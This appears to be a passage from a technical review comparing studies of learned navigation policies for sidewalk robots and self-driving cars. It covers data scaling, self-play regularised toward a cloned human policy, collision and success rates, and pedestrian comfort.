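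Nearly all of the nine models struggled in the 800 scenarios with complex pedestrian behaviour. On long routes, even the best model failed 0.68 times per 100 metres, by colliding, freezing or leaving the pavement. Liu, He and colleagues conclude that the amount of pavement data mattered most. This is plausible, but the models also differed in size, design and how many images they processed per second.

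*SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison by adding data to a single model and testing it in nine reconstructed places that were absent from its training.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation of robot recordings | 65.0% |
| Adding paths from web video | 76.7% |
| Adding simulated drives, including recoveries from near-collisions | 82.2% |
| Adding marked walkable areas and written reasoning | 84.4% |
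| Adding reinforcement learning | 86.1% |

Here web video brought the largest gain. Reinforcement learning, the last step, brought one of the smallest, with three more successes in 180 test cases. This study and the walking-video study measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Guo, Chen and colleagues counted a run as successful if the robot came within 3 metres of the goal with fewer than three collisions. Reinforcement learning mostly helps a policy avoid collisions, but a run with one or two collisions could still count as a success. Their model had also already learned recoveries from the simulated drives, so reinforcement learning had less to add.

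The study therefore supports the view that policies fail to find their way through new places because data are missing. It provides less evidence about crowds, where large models still have trouble. *Narrate2Nav* (2025) reports real-robot tests in four situations but leaves out a fifth, navigating in crowds, because every model, including its own, did worse there. In the tests described in *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), ViNT often headed straight for the goal and intruded on people's space, even though its training data included SCAND.

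### Self-play with a little human data

In self-play, every agent in the simulator runs the same policy, which improves by trial and error. Self-play needs no recorded behaviour, but the agents can settle on conventions that people do not share, such as driving on the wrong side of the road. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving it takes to prevent this. They first cloned a policy h from a small amount of recorded driving and froze it. They then trained a new policy π by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. To the ordinary reinforcement learning loss they added a penalty for departing from the clone:

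λ E[Σ h(a | o) ln(h(a | o) / π(a | o))]

The sum is over all possible actions, E averages over situations that arise during self-play, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when both policies give every action the same probability, and it grows when π avoids actions that are likely under the clone. As in Xu and Karamouzas's reward, the clone influences the policy's actions but does not determine them.

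The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes, in which one car ran the policy and everyone else followed their recorded paths. The table shows how often that car caused a collision.

| Method | Human driving copied | Collisions caused |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a clone | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with a clone | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
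| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |

A policy trained on half an hour of human driving and about 63 years of simulated practice had fewer collisions than one trained to imitate 52 days of driving, which is good evidence for the practice explanation. Increasing the human driving data from 30 minutes to 30 hours made no clear difference. The human data seem to have helped mainly by steering the policy towards human conventions, which takes far fewer examples than learning to drive.

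The comparison understates how much self-play depended on recordings. The 30 minutes include only the driving that the clone copied, but the road maps, starting positions and destinations used for practice came from recorded scenes too. Adding the clone also raised the rate of leaving the road from 0.6% to 1.4%. On the 200 hardest scenes, the improved policies still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases.

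Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies among replayed traffic. The policies caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of tests with replayed traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when every other agent ran the same policy. Training among replayed people may therefore suit a single robot in a crowd better than a crowd of robots that all run the same policy.

Applying this method to crowds would mean moving from roads to open ground, which has no lanes to keep people in order. The cloned policy might then have to supply more of the conventions itself, and half an hour of recorded walking might not be enough.

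### Comfort and conventions

A robot can avoid every collision and still be unpleasant to walk near. Han and colleagues left distance from people out of their scores because a robot travelling beside someone is close without doing anything wrong. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues report asking the people in their robot trials for ratings. Guo, Chen and colleagues use "social compliance" to mean staying on permitted ground, such as pavements and crossings, so a robot that forced people to jump aside could still get a perfect score.

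It may also be difficult to make a policy more comfortable for pedestrians by changing its reward. When Wang and colleagues penalised their policy for coming within 1.2 metres of people, its success rate fell to 85.0% and its rate of collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.4% to 11.5%. The time it spent within 1.2 metres of someone also rose, from 0.19 to 0.42 seconds per run. In Arena, the policy trained without this penalty spent about 2 seconds per run within 0.45 metres of someone. Pedestrians often accept such close passes from one another but may not accept them from a robot.

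The recordings are hard to replace as a source of local conventions. Mirroring made the Toronto policy more reliable, but it also removed any preference for one side. Practice could restore the preference if the people in the simulator kept to their local side, because a robot that did the same would meet fewer of them head-on. Researchers could test this by training one policy among replayed people from Bonn and another among replayed people from Singapore, then testing each in the other's crowd. If the policies learn the convention through practice, each should do worse in the other's crowd, and a short recording of local walkers might be enough to correct the policy.
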